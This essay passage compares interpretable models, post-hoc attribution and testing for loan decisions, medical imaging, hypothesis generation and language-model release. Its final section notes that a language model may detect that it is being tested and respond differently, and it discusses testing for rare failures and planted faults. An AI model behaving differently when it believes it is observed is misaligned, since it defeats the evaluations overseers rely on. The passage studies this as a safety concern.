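### Four decisions

| Task | Main approach | Role for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan | Interpretable model | Small |
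| Classifying medical images | Network, tested at new hospitals | Searching for shortcuts |
| Forming a scientific hypothesis | Whichever model predicts well | Suggesting what to test |
| Releasing a language model | Extensive testing | Investigating particular failures |

Simple models do best on data like credit records, which have a few dozen meaningful measurements and an uncertain outcome. A lender should therefore start with a scorecard and use a network only if it is clearly more accurate than the scorecard on the same test set. Suppose approval takes 600 points and an applicant is refused with 570. The lender can state which entries lost the applicant the most points and which changes would add 30. Rudin warns that the smallest change to the entries may not be the easiest for a particular person, so the lender should offer several options. It should also avoid implying that the changes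 would make the applicant more likely to repay. It should check for discrimination by comparing results across groups, as Krishnan's argument suggests.

**A medical image classifier.** A rule list can't read a scan, so the choice is usually between explaining a network and only testing it. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) argues that opacity matters in medicine when it prevents people from ensuring that a model works in new settings or that a doctor and a machine make good decisions together. Tests on patients and hospitals absent from the training data address the first problem. They should report results by group, since developers trained the melanoma network mainly on images of white skin.

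When doctors use a network to help make decisions, the test should compare how well they decide with and without its attribution maps. A convincing map may not improve their decisions. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which people accepted an AI system's recommendations, correct or not.

Attribution is more useful before the network reaches doctors. Zech and colleagues found that their X-ray network was responding to the word "portable", which recorded the type of machine. Rudin, a leading critic of post-hoc explanation, says that an interpretable model, or even an explanation of the network, would have revealed this. That concession overstates what attribution can do, because it has often missed faults that nobody suspected. Developers should investigate a map that highlights a label in the corner, but a map that highlights no label doesn't prove that the network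 is sound.

Researchers who use a network to find a scientific hypothesis can be less strict about how they get the idea if they are going to test it independently. Breiman's hepatitis example suggests fitting an accurate model first, then finding out which features it relies on, and then checking whether a much simpler model with those features does nearly as well. If no independent test is possible, the network's output becomes the main evidence for the hypothesis, and the network's opacity then matters by Duede's own standard.

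No interpretable model can replace a language model that a developer is preparing to release. Attribution explains one output at a time, but the developer needs to know how the language model will behave in conversations that nobody has thought of. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from tests, which developers usually report in a document called a system card.

Rare failures are the main difficulty with testing. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 random conversations has a 90% chance of missing it. At a million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times daily. Testers can find more failures by looking for them deliberately, but the results then don't show how often failures will occur in ordinary use. A language model may also detect signs that it is being tested and respond differently, which a credit model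 can't do.

Once testers have found a failure, they can use attribution to investigate it. ContextCite can suggest which passage of a prompt led to a harmful answer, and deleting that passage is a quick way to check. Circuit analysis might show whether many failures share a mechanism, though the circuits and parameter pieces found so far leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained. A developer who cites a model's internals as a reason to release it should therefore also report whether altering the relevant part changed the model's behaviour as predicted, and how often the same method missed faults the developer had planted.
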